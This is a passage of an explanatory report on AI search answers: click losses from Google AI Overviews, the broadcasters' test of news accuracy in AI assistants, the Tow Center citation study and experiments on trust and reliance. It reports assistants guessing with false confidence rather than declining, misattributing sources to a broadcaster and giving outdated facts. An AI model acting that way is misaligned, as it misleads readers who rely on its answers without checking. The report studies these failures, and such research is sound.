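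People can use both the overview and the links on Google's results page. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." Just below it was a link to a Daily Mail article about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death. A test of overviews would count that search as a failure, even though Punwasi could have used the link to correct the error.

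## The 2026 field experiment on clicks lost to AI Overviews

In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen measured how many clicks AI Overviews take away from the links below them by hiding the overviews from some people and showing them to others. Publishers need those clicks, and readers can use the links to correct an overview's mistakes only if they read that far.

Most earlier studies had compared searches that showed an overview with searches that did not, but Google decides which searches get one. Someone who types "Lufthansa" wants a website and will click through to it, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound is more likely to see an overview but might not have clicked on anything before overviews existed either. Comparing traffic before and after May 2024 avoids this problem, but people also took up ChatGPT and Google changed its ranking over the same period.

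### Hiding overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans through Prolific, the website that Allcott and colleagues had used for their Bing experiment. Participants had to search mainly with Google and browse only with Chrome on a desktop computer. Their browsing history also had to show that they used the computer for more than paid surveys. According to PPC Land, 3,710 people began the screening and 1,065 took part. Nineteen of those excluded rated search results for Google. The researchers had aimed for about 1,500 participants in the plan they registered beforehand, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), but had calculated that 125 in each group were enough to detect a five-point change in clicks.

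Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, results pages and clicks for two weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

Random assignment makes groups alike, apart from chance differences, in everything that affects clicking, including things nobody measured. The extension changed nothing on the page except the overviews, so they must have caused any difference between the first two groups that was too large to be explained by chance. Over 95 percent of people in these groups noticed no change or were unsure, so guessing the experiment's purpose can have affected few people's clicks.

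The extension also recorded when it hid an overview, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both groups. When Google did not try to show an overview, the groups clicked about equally often, 0.63 times per search in the control group and 0.66 in the other. A large gap in those searches would have suggested that the groups differed in something other than overviews.

### One click lost in every ten searches

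In the April draft of the paper, people made 0.38 organic clicks per search when they saw an overview and 0.61 when the extension hid it. These figures include clicks on the overview's own citations. A revision in June changed the results slightly:

| | April draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by the first two groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
| Share of searches that triggered an overview | 42% | 41% |
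| Organic clicks per search, overview shown | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Organic clicks per search, overview hidden | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Effect of an overview on organic clicks | −38% | −39.8% |
| Zero-click searches, overview shown | 72% | 73% |
| Zero-click searches, overview hidden | 54% | 54% |
| Effect of an overview on zero-click searches | +33% | +34.5% |

In their summary of the revision, Agarwal and Sen write that an overview reduced organic clicks by 39.8 percent and increased searches without a click by 34.5 percent. Both percentages are relative to the page without an overview. Relative to the page with an overview, hiding it raises clicks by about 68 percent, because the same difference of a quarter of a click is divided by 0.37 instead of 0.62. The revision covers the same number of people but 2,043 fewer searches, which probably explains why the averages changed. PPC Land does not give a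 reason for the smaller number of searches.

The 39.8 percent applies only to searches that trigger an overview. Using the April figures, the average loss across all searches is

0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38) ≈ 0.10

or about one click in every ten searches. The June figures give the same result. Without overviews, these people would have made about 6.2 organic clicks in ten searches, so websites as a whole lost roughly 16 percent of their clicks from Google.

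PPC Land reports that informational queries made up 71 percent of searches, and that hiding overviews added 0.26 clicks per informational query. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on navigational and transactional queries, though they had fewer of these. A health site that explains painkillers is therefore at greater risk of losing clicks to overviews than an airline is.

The loss of clicks came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80 percent of them. An overview in that position cut clicks on the first link from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Overviews lower down made no difference. This does not prove that moving the top overviews down would restore the clicks, because Google chose the positions and may place overviews lower on searches where people are likely to click anyway.

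### Little sign that users missed them

After the two weeks, participants rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find, each on a five-point scale. Average ratings were about 4 both with and without overviews. In an interview with Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal suggested that this is because people use the overview when it is there, as the first thing on the page, but are just as content with links when it is missing.

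Radsch goes further in *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026), concluding that overviews "give users nothing". The survey cannot support this conclusion. Agarwal acknowledged that someone might find each search slightly more convenient and not remember it two weeks later. The questions also measured what people thought of the information, not whether they had found the right answer.

Advertising clicks did not change measurably either. People clicked on an advertisement about twice per hundred searches that triggered an overview, whether or not they saw the overview. Such clicks are so rare that the experiment could have missed a commercially important change, but there is no sign that Google lost advertising clicks as publishers lost clicks to their sites.

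The effect on the number of searches is also uncertain. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, the control group made 98 searches on average, and those with hidden overviews made five fewer. The margin of error runs from 22 fewer searches to 12 more, so the difference could easily be chance, but the experiment also does not rule out Google's claim that overviews make people search more.

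According to Lazuk (*Examining New Research*, 2026), a second experiment, published by Stephanie Wang and four colleagues in August 2026, also found fewer visits to publishers and no improvement in users' experience.

### The group sent to AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, making 0.36 organic clicks per search compared with 0.53 in the control group across all its searches, according to PPC Land's account of the revision. The real gap may be wider because the researchers counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, even if the person asked several questions.

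However, many people left this group. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a different one that added a code to Google's web address to bring back a plain page of links. The researchers counted people in the second group as having dropped out when they first searched with that code. Those who remained may have been people who seldom click on links anyway, so Agarwal and Sen call these results exploratory and do not claim that AI Mode caused the whole difference.

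Even those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group did, the quality of information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. The true drop was probably larger, since the unhappiest people had presumably left. These low scores also show that the survey could detect a large change in people's experience, which makes the flat ratings for overviews more believable.

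The result is some evidence that people resist losing their links, but the extension was a harsh test of AI Mode. It sent every query there without giving users a choice, even when they only wanted to reach an airline's website. Someone who chooses AI Mode to plan a holiday may like it much better.

### Pew, Wikipedia and Reddit

The Pew panel had produced a similar result a year earlier. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded what the panel's 900 members did after each of 91,121 visits to a Google results page in March 2025. Members clicked on a result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They also stopped browsing more often after visiting a page with an overview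 (26 percent of visits) than after visiting a page without one (16 percent).

These click rates are much lower than the experiment's, perhaps partly because Pew counted only the next thing a person did, while Agarwal and Sen counted every click. The relative difference is similar, though, at a little under half. Pew's panel represented American adults better than the experiment's Prolific users, who all browse with Chrome.

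The Pew study's weakness is that Google chose which searches had overviews. The researchers adjusted for the length of the query, whether it was a question, and whether it contained a noun and a verb. The gap remained, but they make no causal claim, since queries that match on all of these can still come from people who want different things. They also collected the results pages in April, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview after the panel saw them. Google said the study had a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The experiment avoided these problems and still found a large drop.

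*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines the effects of AI Overviews on one website, Wikipedia, which publishes how many readers each article gets from search engines. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where Google launched overviews in May 2024. Most readers of the German and French editions live in countries that did not have overviews until 2025. The researchers matched about half a million English articles with their German versions, and a similar number with their French ones, and followed them from December 2023 to December 2024.

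Search traffic to Wikipedia fell in all three languages, but traffic to the English edition fell by 5.45 percent relative to the German and 4.82 percent relative to the French. An earlier version of the paper estimated the loss at about 15 percent. The newer figures amount to about 100 million lost visits a month. They are averages over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries without overviews, from other search engines and from searches that triggered no overview. If the whole loss came from American readers, they made about 13 percent fewer visits from search. That estimate is probably too high, because Google extended overviews to Britain and India, among other countries, in August 2024.

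This method assumes that English traffic would otherwise have moved in step with traffic in the other languages, as it roughly did before the launch. The estimated loss would still be distinguishable from zero if the languages had drifted apart afterwards by up to 40 percent of the largest earlier change for German, or 35 percent for French, but a larger drift could account for it. A comparison with Japanese gave a loss of 16.5 percent, which the researchers treat only as support for the direction of the effect. The evidence that Wikipedia lost traffic is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how much it lost.

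Reddit, the discussion site, seems to have gained activity from AI Overviews. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares 70,683 general Reddit communities with 34,329 mostly adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. The adult communities serve as a comparison group because Google keeps sexually explicit communities out of overviews but allows them in ordinary links. After Google extended overviews beyond the United States in August 2024, daily comments in the general communities rose by 12.0 percent relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent.

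Their explanation is that an overview can answer a factual question but can't replace people's accounts of their own experience. Someone who wants to know the capital of France has no reason to read further, but someone who wonders what it is like to live in Paris may follow a link to the discussion. The effect on comments was 2.3 times as large in communities based on opinion and experience as in those based on facts. After Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, this advantage disappeared for comments and shrank by 59 percent for the number of commenters. People who can ask an answer engine follow-up questions may need forums less.

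The Reddit result does not contradict the experiment, because a community can gain comments even as it loses visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also note that Reddit seldom ranks among the top links for many searches, but that overviews cite it very often, following its data-sharing agreement with Google. It therefore had less traffic to lose than Wikipedia and more to gain. Overviews may not have caused the whole increase in comments. Even the fact-based communities gained comments, although they should have suffered most if overviews replace Reddit as a source of facts. General discussion on Reddit may have been growing faster than adult discussion for other reasons.

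### Are the remaining clicks better?

Google's main defence is that overviews remove clicks of little value. In August 2025, the head of Google Search wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) that total organic clicks were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks". Reid defined these as clicks after which the user does not quickly go back. Google published no figures with either claim.

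In the June revision, the researchers tested whether overviews had mainly removed visits that people would have quickly abandoned. If so, the remaining visits should have looked better on average. The researchers measured how often people returned to the results with the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. The first measure is close to Google's own definition of a bad click. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reported that visits were much the same whether or not the extension had hidden overviews.

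Google may be measuring something the experiment did not. Citations in overviews supplied only about 8 percent of clicks in the experiment, too few to judge the quality of those clicks separately. The researchers also could not see whether visitors later bought anything. In the interview with Seufert, Sen said the two sides might be "talking past each other", but that any explanation from Google would still have to account for why the three measures showed no difference.

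Better clicks would also have to be much better to make up for the loss. If overviews remove 39.8 percent of a publisher's clicks on a set of searches, each remaining click has to be worth 66 percent more to leave the publisher where it was:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.398) ≈ 1.66

Reid's claim about total clicks is harder to dismiss. If overviews cut clicks by 16 percent across all searches, about 19 percent more searches would offset the loss, and Google reports strong growth in searches. But some sites can lose a lot of traffic even if the total is stable, and Reid acknowledged that traffic was shifting towards forums, videos and podcasts.

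In July 2026 Nick Fox wrote that Google's AI features alone were sending "billions of clicks to websites every week". PPC Land pointed out that the figure has no denominator. Google handles about 96 billion searches a week, so one lost click for every ten searches would come to more than 9 billion. That estimate is very rough because it applies a result from American desktops to the whole world. It is already net of the clicks that citations bring in, while Fox's figure doesn't account for the clicks that overviews prevent.

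### What publishers report

Publishers have described losses far greater than 16 percent. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the Competition and Markets Authority that click-through rates fell by as much as 89 percent in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Xu and colleagues cite the music site Stereogum, which said it lost 70 percent of its advertising revenue and blamed overviews, and the travel blog The Planet D, which shut down after its traffic fell by 90 percent.

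Such cases attract attention because they are extreme. A survey of premium publishers by the trade group Digital Content Next found a median fall of 10 percent in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. Some of the losses began too early for overviews to be the only cause. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but Google launched overviews only in the last year of that period.

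AI Overviews send some publishers more visitors than the experiment's average would suggest. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reported one site's estimate that Google's AI features had supplied 21 percent of its clicks from Google before it opted out of them. The site's ordinary links may have gained some clicks after it opted out, so its net loss may have been smaller than 21 percent.

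Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns between $9 and $31 from advertising per thousand page views, or roughly one to three cents per visit. In the experiment, hiding overviews gave websites about 7.6 extra clicks per person over two weeks. At that rate, overviews cost publishers around $2 to $6 a year in advertising revenue for each active desktop user. This small amount per reader adds up to a serious loss for a site with millions of readers. The estimate doesn't include lost subscriptions.

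### Phones and longer habits

The experiment covered only desktop computers, although many people search mainly on their phones. The loss of clicks may be larger on phones, because an overview fills more of a small screen and, as Chapekis and colleagues note, may show none of its sources until the user taps "Show more". But some people searching on a phone may want only a quick fact and never have intended to visit a site, which would make the loss smaller. Neither the experiment nor the Wikipedia study reports separate results for phones and computers.

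Two weeks is also too short to show how habits develop. About 60 percent of participants kept the extension after their final payment, and the researchers then swapped the first two groups, so that people who had been seeing overviews no longer did. The results were consistent with those of the first two weeks, so the effect emerges quickly and does not depend on which condition came first. However, people who keep a research extension without pay may not be typical.

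Sen told Seufert that the effect could grow or shrink over several years. People might learn to scroll past overviews, as many do with advertisements, and clicks would recover. Or Google might move more searches to something like AI Mode, and clicks would fall further.

### Will publishers write less?

Answer engines need pages to retrieve, so if fewer visits lead publishers to produce less, the answers will eventually get worse, even for people who never click a link. The experiment cannot test this because it measured readers for two weeks, and a publisher may take years to close a section or stop hiring.

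The clearest evidence of shrinking supply comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Zhang and colleagues cite research by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, which found that the number of questions fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. When programmers ask ChatGPT instead of posting a question, nobody writes a public answer for others to find. But this is the effect of a chatbot on a site whose readers are also its writers, whereas a newspaper can lose readers without immediately losing its reporters.

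Wikipedia is in between, since it carries no advertising but depends on volunteers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to earlier research suggesting that people contribute more when they have a larger audience. A study of Wikipedia after ChatGPT's release found that articles resembling ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than others, but it found weaker evidence that people also edited them less. On Reddit, where comments increased, Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of new posts.

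Economic models suggest that publishers might change what they write before they stop writing. In *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (2026), readers choose between an AI summary and producers who each aim at a particular audience. If the AI is unreliable enough, nobody uses it and producers carry on as before. As it improves, it can attract readers whom no producer suits well, but producers can still offer more to readers whose interests they match closely. This would favour specialized work over general explanations. However, the model excludes by assumption the possibility that AI drives producers out altogether, so it cannot show whether they would survive.

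*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) models publishers that compete for credit in generated answers instead of a high position among the links, and analyses when their repeated rewriting settles into a stable state. But credit alone will not pay reporters if so few people click on citations, so publishers would also need money. In October 2026, Google was testing payments to publishers for content in AI Overviews, according to MediaPost's *Google Experiment Pays Publishers For AI Overview Content* (2026).

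## The European broadcasters' test of AI assistants on news questions

Besides losing visits, news publishers risk having answer engines misreport their work under the publishers' names. The BBC tested four AI assistants on news questions in December 2024 and found significant problems in about half the answers. It then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, to see whether this also happened in other countries. The EBU published the results in October 2025 in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

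Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions. The questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", came from real searches. The broadcasters began each one with an instruction to use their own reporting where possible.

After the organizers removed the assistants' names, journalists at each broadcaster rated the answers, 2,709 in all. They judged accuracy, sourcing and context, whether the answer separated fact from opinion, and whether it added opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. On each criterion, they could report no problem, some problem or a significant problem. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

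### Bad sources and wrong facts

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31 percent. Accuracy came next, at 20 percent including misquotations. The assistants differed greatly in sourcing, but much less in accuracy:

| Share of answers with a significant problem | Perplexity | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | All four |
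|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 30% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Accuracy, leaving out quotations | 16% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 17% |
| Quotations, where the answer had any | 11% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| Missing context | 10% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 14% |

Gemini produced more than half of all the significant sourcing problems. Without it, the headline figure would have been about 34 percent instead of 45 percent. Yet Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors, not counting errors in quotations. Its users were slightly less likely than ChatGPT's to be misled about the facts, but they would have found those facts much harder to check.

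Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers. It also often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the causes "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC. Gemini had been instructed to use CBC's reporting, and the EBU suspects that it credited CBC without actually doing so. If so, the 72 percent may be too high for ordinary users, who seldom name a news organization in their questions.

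A simple question produced one of the clearest factual errors. Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot at the end of May who the pope was, it named Francis but also said in the same response that he had died on April 21. ChatGPT and Gemini also named Francis.

### Why news is harder than stable facts

The assistants did better on most questions about settled facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47 percent of those about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. Oumi's test, in which AI Overviews were right about nine times in ten, also used questions with fixed answers.

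A news article can be correct when published and wrong a week later. Francis had been pope for 12 years, so a great many pages named him as pope, and few publishers update old articles. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Death tolls are especially difficult because they may rise every day. An assistant that combines several reports without accounting for their dates can produce an account that was never true.

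News sources also contradict each other. Copilot told Radio-Canada that American tariffs matched those of the country's trading partners, presenting as fact a White House explanation that several economists had rejected. Governments also publish false news stories for others to repeat, while few people have a reason to falsify trivia such as the date Bob Marley's museum opened. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, cited Russian state media for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

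Finally, the assistant may not have access to the best report, because many publishers block AI companies' crawlers. The broadcasters lifted their own blocks for the test and restored them afterwards, so people asking the same questions on another day may have got answers from poorer sources. Radio-Canada found that 58 percent of the sources ChatGPT cited in its answers to the broadcaster were Wikipedia pages. The EBU suggests this may be because CBC/Radio-Canada is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI.

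### The Tow Center's 60 percent

Blocked crawlers also affected an earlier test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, published in the Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Over 60 percent of the 1,600 responses were wrong.

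This figure measures how often the tools failed to trace a passage to the article it came from, so it is not a general error rate for answer engines. People rarely need to trace a passage this way, and a tool that fails at it may still correctly answer a question about the events in the article. The average also gives the eight tools equal weight, regardless of how many people use each one. Perplexity was wrong 37 percent of the time and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, 94 percent.

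The choice of excerpts also favoured ordinary search, because the researchers used only those for which Google listed the original article among its first three results. They wanted a task that is easy with a search engine, and acknowledged that it might not reflect how people normally use these tools. Some publishers in the sample blocked the tools' crawlers, and the researchers expected the tools to decline to answer questions about those publishers' articles.

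Most of the tools guessed instead of declining to answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles than the cheaper versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. Blocking a tool did not reliably keep a publisher's articles out of its results. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it, though it may have found some of them quoted or republished on other sites.

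Access to a publisher's content did not guarantee a correct answer. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, which uses the same crawler as Bing, but it declined more questions than it answered. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner had a content agreement with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts.

The assistants in the broadcasters' test refused only 0.5 percent of the questions, down from 3 percent in the BBC's first round. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported a NewsGuard finding that chatbots' rate of spreading false information had doubled in a year, as companies gave them access to the web and had them answer more questions. These changes also made the chatbots more useful, since a chatbot that declines every difficult question avoids errors but is little help with the news.

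### Objections to the broadcasters' ratings

The most obvious objection to the test is that its models are out of date. By the time the EBU published its results, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 for free users, although free Gemini users still had the model from the test. The EBU accepts that its method is too slow, since journalists sometimes needed several hours to check one answer. Factual questions with definite answers are quicker to mark. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) used 2,100 such questions, drawn from the BBC's same-day reporting, to test six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026.

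Another complaint is that paid versions might have done better. The EBU tested the free versions because most people probably use them, and because it thinks accurate news should not depend on paying. The Tow Center's results suggest that paid versions do not always make fewer errors.

The journalists' employers had an interest in the outcome. Broadcasters compete with answer engines for audiences, and the EBU used the results to ask regulators for action and AI companies for more control over its members' content. The BBC had threatened to sue Perplexity, and there was also the Canadian lawsuit. Hiding the assistants' names made it harder to favour one company over another, and Perplexity had the fewest significant problems. But the journalists knew they were marking AI answers and may have been harsher than a neutral reader. The project teams checked every significant problem for evidence,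 but they also worked for the broadcasters.

The share of answers rated as having a significant problem ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, but chance alone would not produce a range that wide. The EBU thinks some journalists were probably stricter than others, despite shared instructions and examples. The assistants may also have performed worse in some languages.

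How the test defined a problem matters even more. Any answer without a direct link counted as having a significant sourcing problem, even if it was entirely true. When NOS asked whether Turkey was in the EU, Gemini replied that such a widely known fact did not need a link to a recent NOS report, and many readers would agree. The journalists also objected to small changes of meaning. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE criticized ChatGPT for writing that the politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when the source it used suggested a lack of "preparation".

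The 20 percent for accuracy is therefore closer to what most people would call an error rate, and the 45 percent does not mean that almost half the answers were false. The EBU defends its strict standard on the grounds that a single mistake about health, security or a conflict can do serious harm. It admits that news organizations make the same types of mistakes, but argues that they have ways to find and correct them.

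The broadcasters' test did not measure how often people get wrong information when they look up news without an AI assistant. The journalists did not rate the broadcasters' own articles by the same criteria, and nobody answered the 30 questions using a list of links. A reader who opened an old article about the earthquake could also have found the wrong death toll.

### Have the answers improved?

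The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, the only broadcaster to take part in both rounds. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent of 362 in December 2024 to 37 percent of 237 about six months later. The drop is too large to be due to chance, and it came even though the BBC had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round. But the organizers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which may have made the test easier.

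Accuracy improved less. The share of answers with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31 to 25 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Gemini improved most, from 46 to 25 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 percent of respondents to an international Reuters Institute survey used chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier.

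In a 2026 audit, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The closest figure in the broadcasters' test is the 48 percent of answers with any inaccuracy, however minor. The lower figure may reflect better models, but Forum AI used different questions and raters, and only two of the same assistants. When it also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 percent of the election answers failed, so the results depend heavily on what counts as a failure.

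In a NewsGuard audit, ten Western chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 24 percent of the time (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*). Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53 percent of the time, mostly because they often declined to answer. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, so its failure rate does not measure how often chatbots spread falsehoods.

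One audit did compare chatbots with search engines. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025, and put them to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. Huo (2026) reported in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots debunked most of the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the chatbots.

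Thirty questions about propaganda cannot show whether AI assistants or search engines are better for news in general. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that readers would be safer with links, especially because it comes from one of the 22 broadcasters that had rated the assistants harshly a year earlier.

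## Experiments on whether people trust AI answers and check them

A wrong answer does little harm to a reader who doubts it and looks further. Opinion polls are a poor guide to how often readers do this, because they usually measure whether people say they trust AI, which is only loosely related to what people do with a particular answer.

Stated trust is what people say about AI answers when asked, while reliance is acting on an answer without checking it. For example, if an AI overview says that ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe together, someone with a headache relies on it by taking both without looking further. They may do this even if they say AI is untrustworthy. Appropriate reliance means acting on correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so someone who accepts every answer from an engine that is right nine times in ten relies on it inappropriately when it is wrong.

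In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 participants in a study of an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature rated how much they trusted its output "without additional human checking". The average rating was 3.02 out of 5. The paper does not treat high ratings as evidence that people would skip the checks, because the tool already required some and participants may have thought the question was about extra ones.

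### The same text under two labels

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested how the presentation of an answer affects how much people say they trust it. In spring 2024 they recruited 4,927 American adults through Prolific. The sample roughly matched the population in gender and ethnicity, but only 9 percent of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22 percent of American adults.

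Each participant read answers to nine searches, on questions such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control would lead to more or less crime. The text came from Google's generated answers, which Li and Aral had collected that January, before Google renamed them AI Overviews. One group saw the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet, with a note that AI had not written it. Four more groups saw the AI version with something added. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

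| Difference from the plain AI answer | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours marking well-supported and doubtful claims | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Percentage of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of how the system works | −0.01 | +0.01 |

Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but the difference is only 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. When they randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times, a gap at least that large appeared in 27 percent of the trials, so it could easily be chance. The gap in willingness to share is larger and more reliable. Participants rated an answer almost the same whether or not they thought AI had written it, although many people tell pollsters that they distrust AI answers.

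The helpfulness percentages were random numbers, unrelated to the quality of the answers. Answers with a low percentage still scored 0.21 points lower than answers with a high one. The average effect of the percentages was close to zero because high and low numbers had opposite effects.

### Links that lead nowhere

Links to sources increased trust, and replacing one with a bad link did not measurably reduce it. For seven of the nine searches, Li and Aral sometimes replaced one of Google's links with a broken link (five searches) or a link to an irrelevant page (two searches). Answers with a bad link scored 0.02 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

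This comparison left out the other two searches because Google's own citations were already faulty. Its answer about how governments fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

Each altered answer had only one bad link, and participants had to click it to find out, which few seem to have done. People who saw links made 0.33 more clicks per page than people who didn't, or about one extra click for every three answers if all the extra clicks were on links. They also spent about six seconds longer on each page, which is not enough time to read a source. Just seeing the links probably reassured people, which is worrying because so many AI Overviews contain statements that their cited pages do not support.

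Li and Aral also report that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it and clicked more, but both effects are tiny. Each extra point of trust was associated with about one second less on a page where people spent around 50 seconds, and the click counts include the clicks people made to enter their ratings.

Participants earned a flat $2.40 and had no decision to make, so the experiment measured what they thought of the answers, not whether they would have acted on them. Li and Aral also warned participants that some of the information might be fictitious, which could have affected their ratings.

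### Twenty-seven wrong answers

Measuring reliance requires a task with a right answer. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery business and make five choices, each between two SUVs. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search tool that returned a list of links from Bing. The other 51 used a tool that the researchers, who work at Microsoft, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It answered in plain language but did not cite sources or hold a conversation.

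People took 1.6 minutes on average to decide with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with the links. On the first four pairs, they chose correctly 95 percent of the time with AI and 92 percent with links, which is no real difference. They also enjoyed the AI tool more, rating the experience 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the links.

The fifth pair deliberately included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. This made the roomier vehicle look smaller. Among people using links, 93 percent still chose correctly, compared with 47 percent of those using AI.

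All 51 AI users chose the vehicle the tool favoured. This was the wrong vehicle for the 27 who got a wrong answer and the right one for the other 24. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was abnormally small for such a large vehicle. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so a survey taken afterwards would not have revealed the problem.

How people asked also mattered. Most of those who got a wrong answer from a single query had pasted the whole question into the tool. All 11 people who asked four or more questions received correct answers. Smaller questions gave the model fewer chances to make a mistake, though these people may not have been trying to check its answers.

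The researchers chose a question that the model usually got wrong, so the 47 percent success rate is not typical. They also ran the experiment in spring 2023, and a current answer engine would probably retrieve a page with the right measurement and link to it. People spending their own money on a car might also check more carefully than people earning $4 for an online task. The finding that people noticed nothing wrong is the most likely to last, since today's errors are just as fluent.

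### Colouring the doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues warned some participants about measurements that might be unreliable. A language model assigns a probability to each word or number it writes, and a low probability can be a sign of a guess. The researchers used the older GPT-3 because these probabilities were not available for GPT-3.5. They marked a measurement in red if its probability was 50 percent or less. Some participants also saw the more probable measurements in green, and a control group saw no colours.

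The 120 participants compared three pairs of vehicles, and the last pair was again difficult for the model. Only 26 percent of the control group chose correctly on that pair, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red and 58 percent of those who saw both colours.

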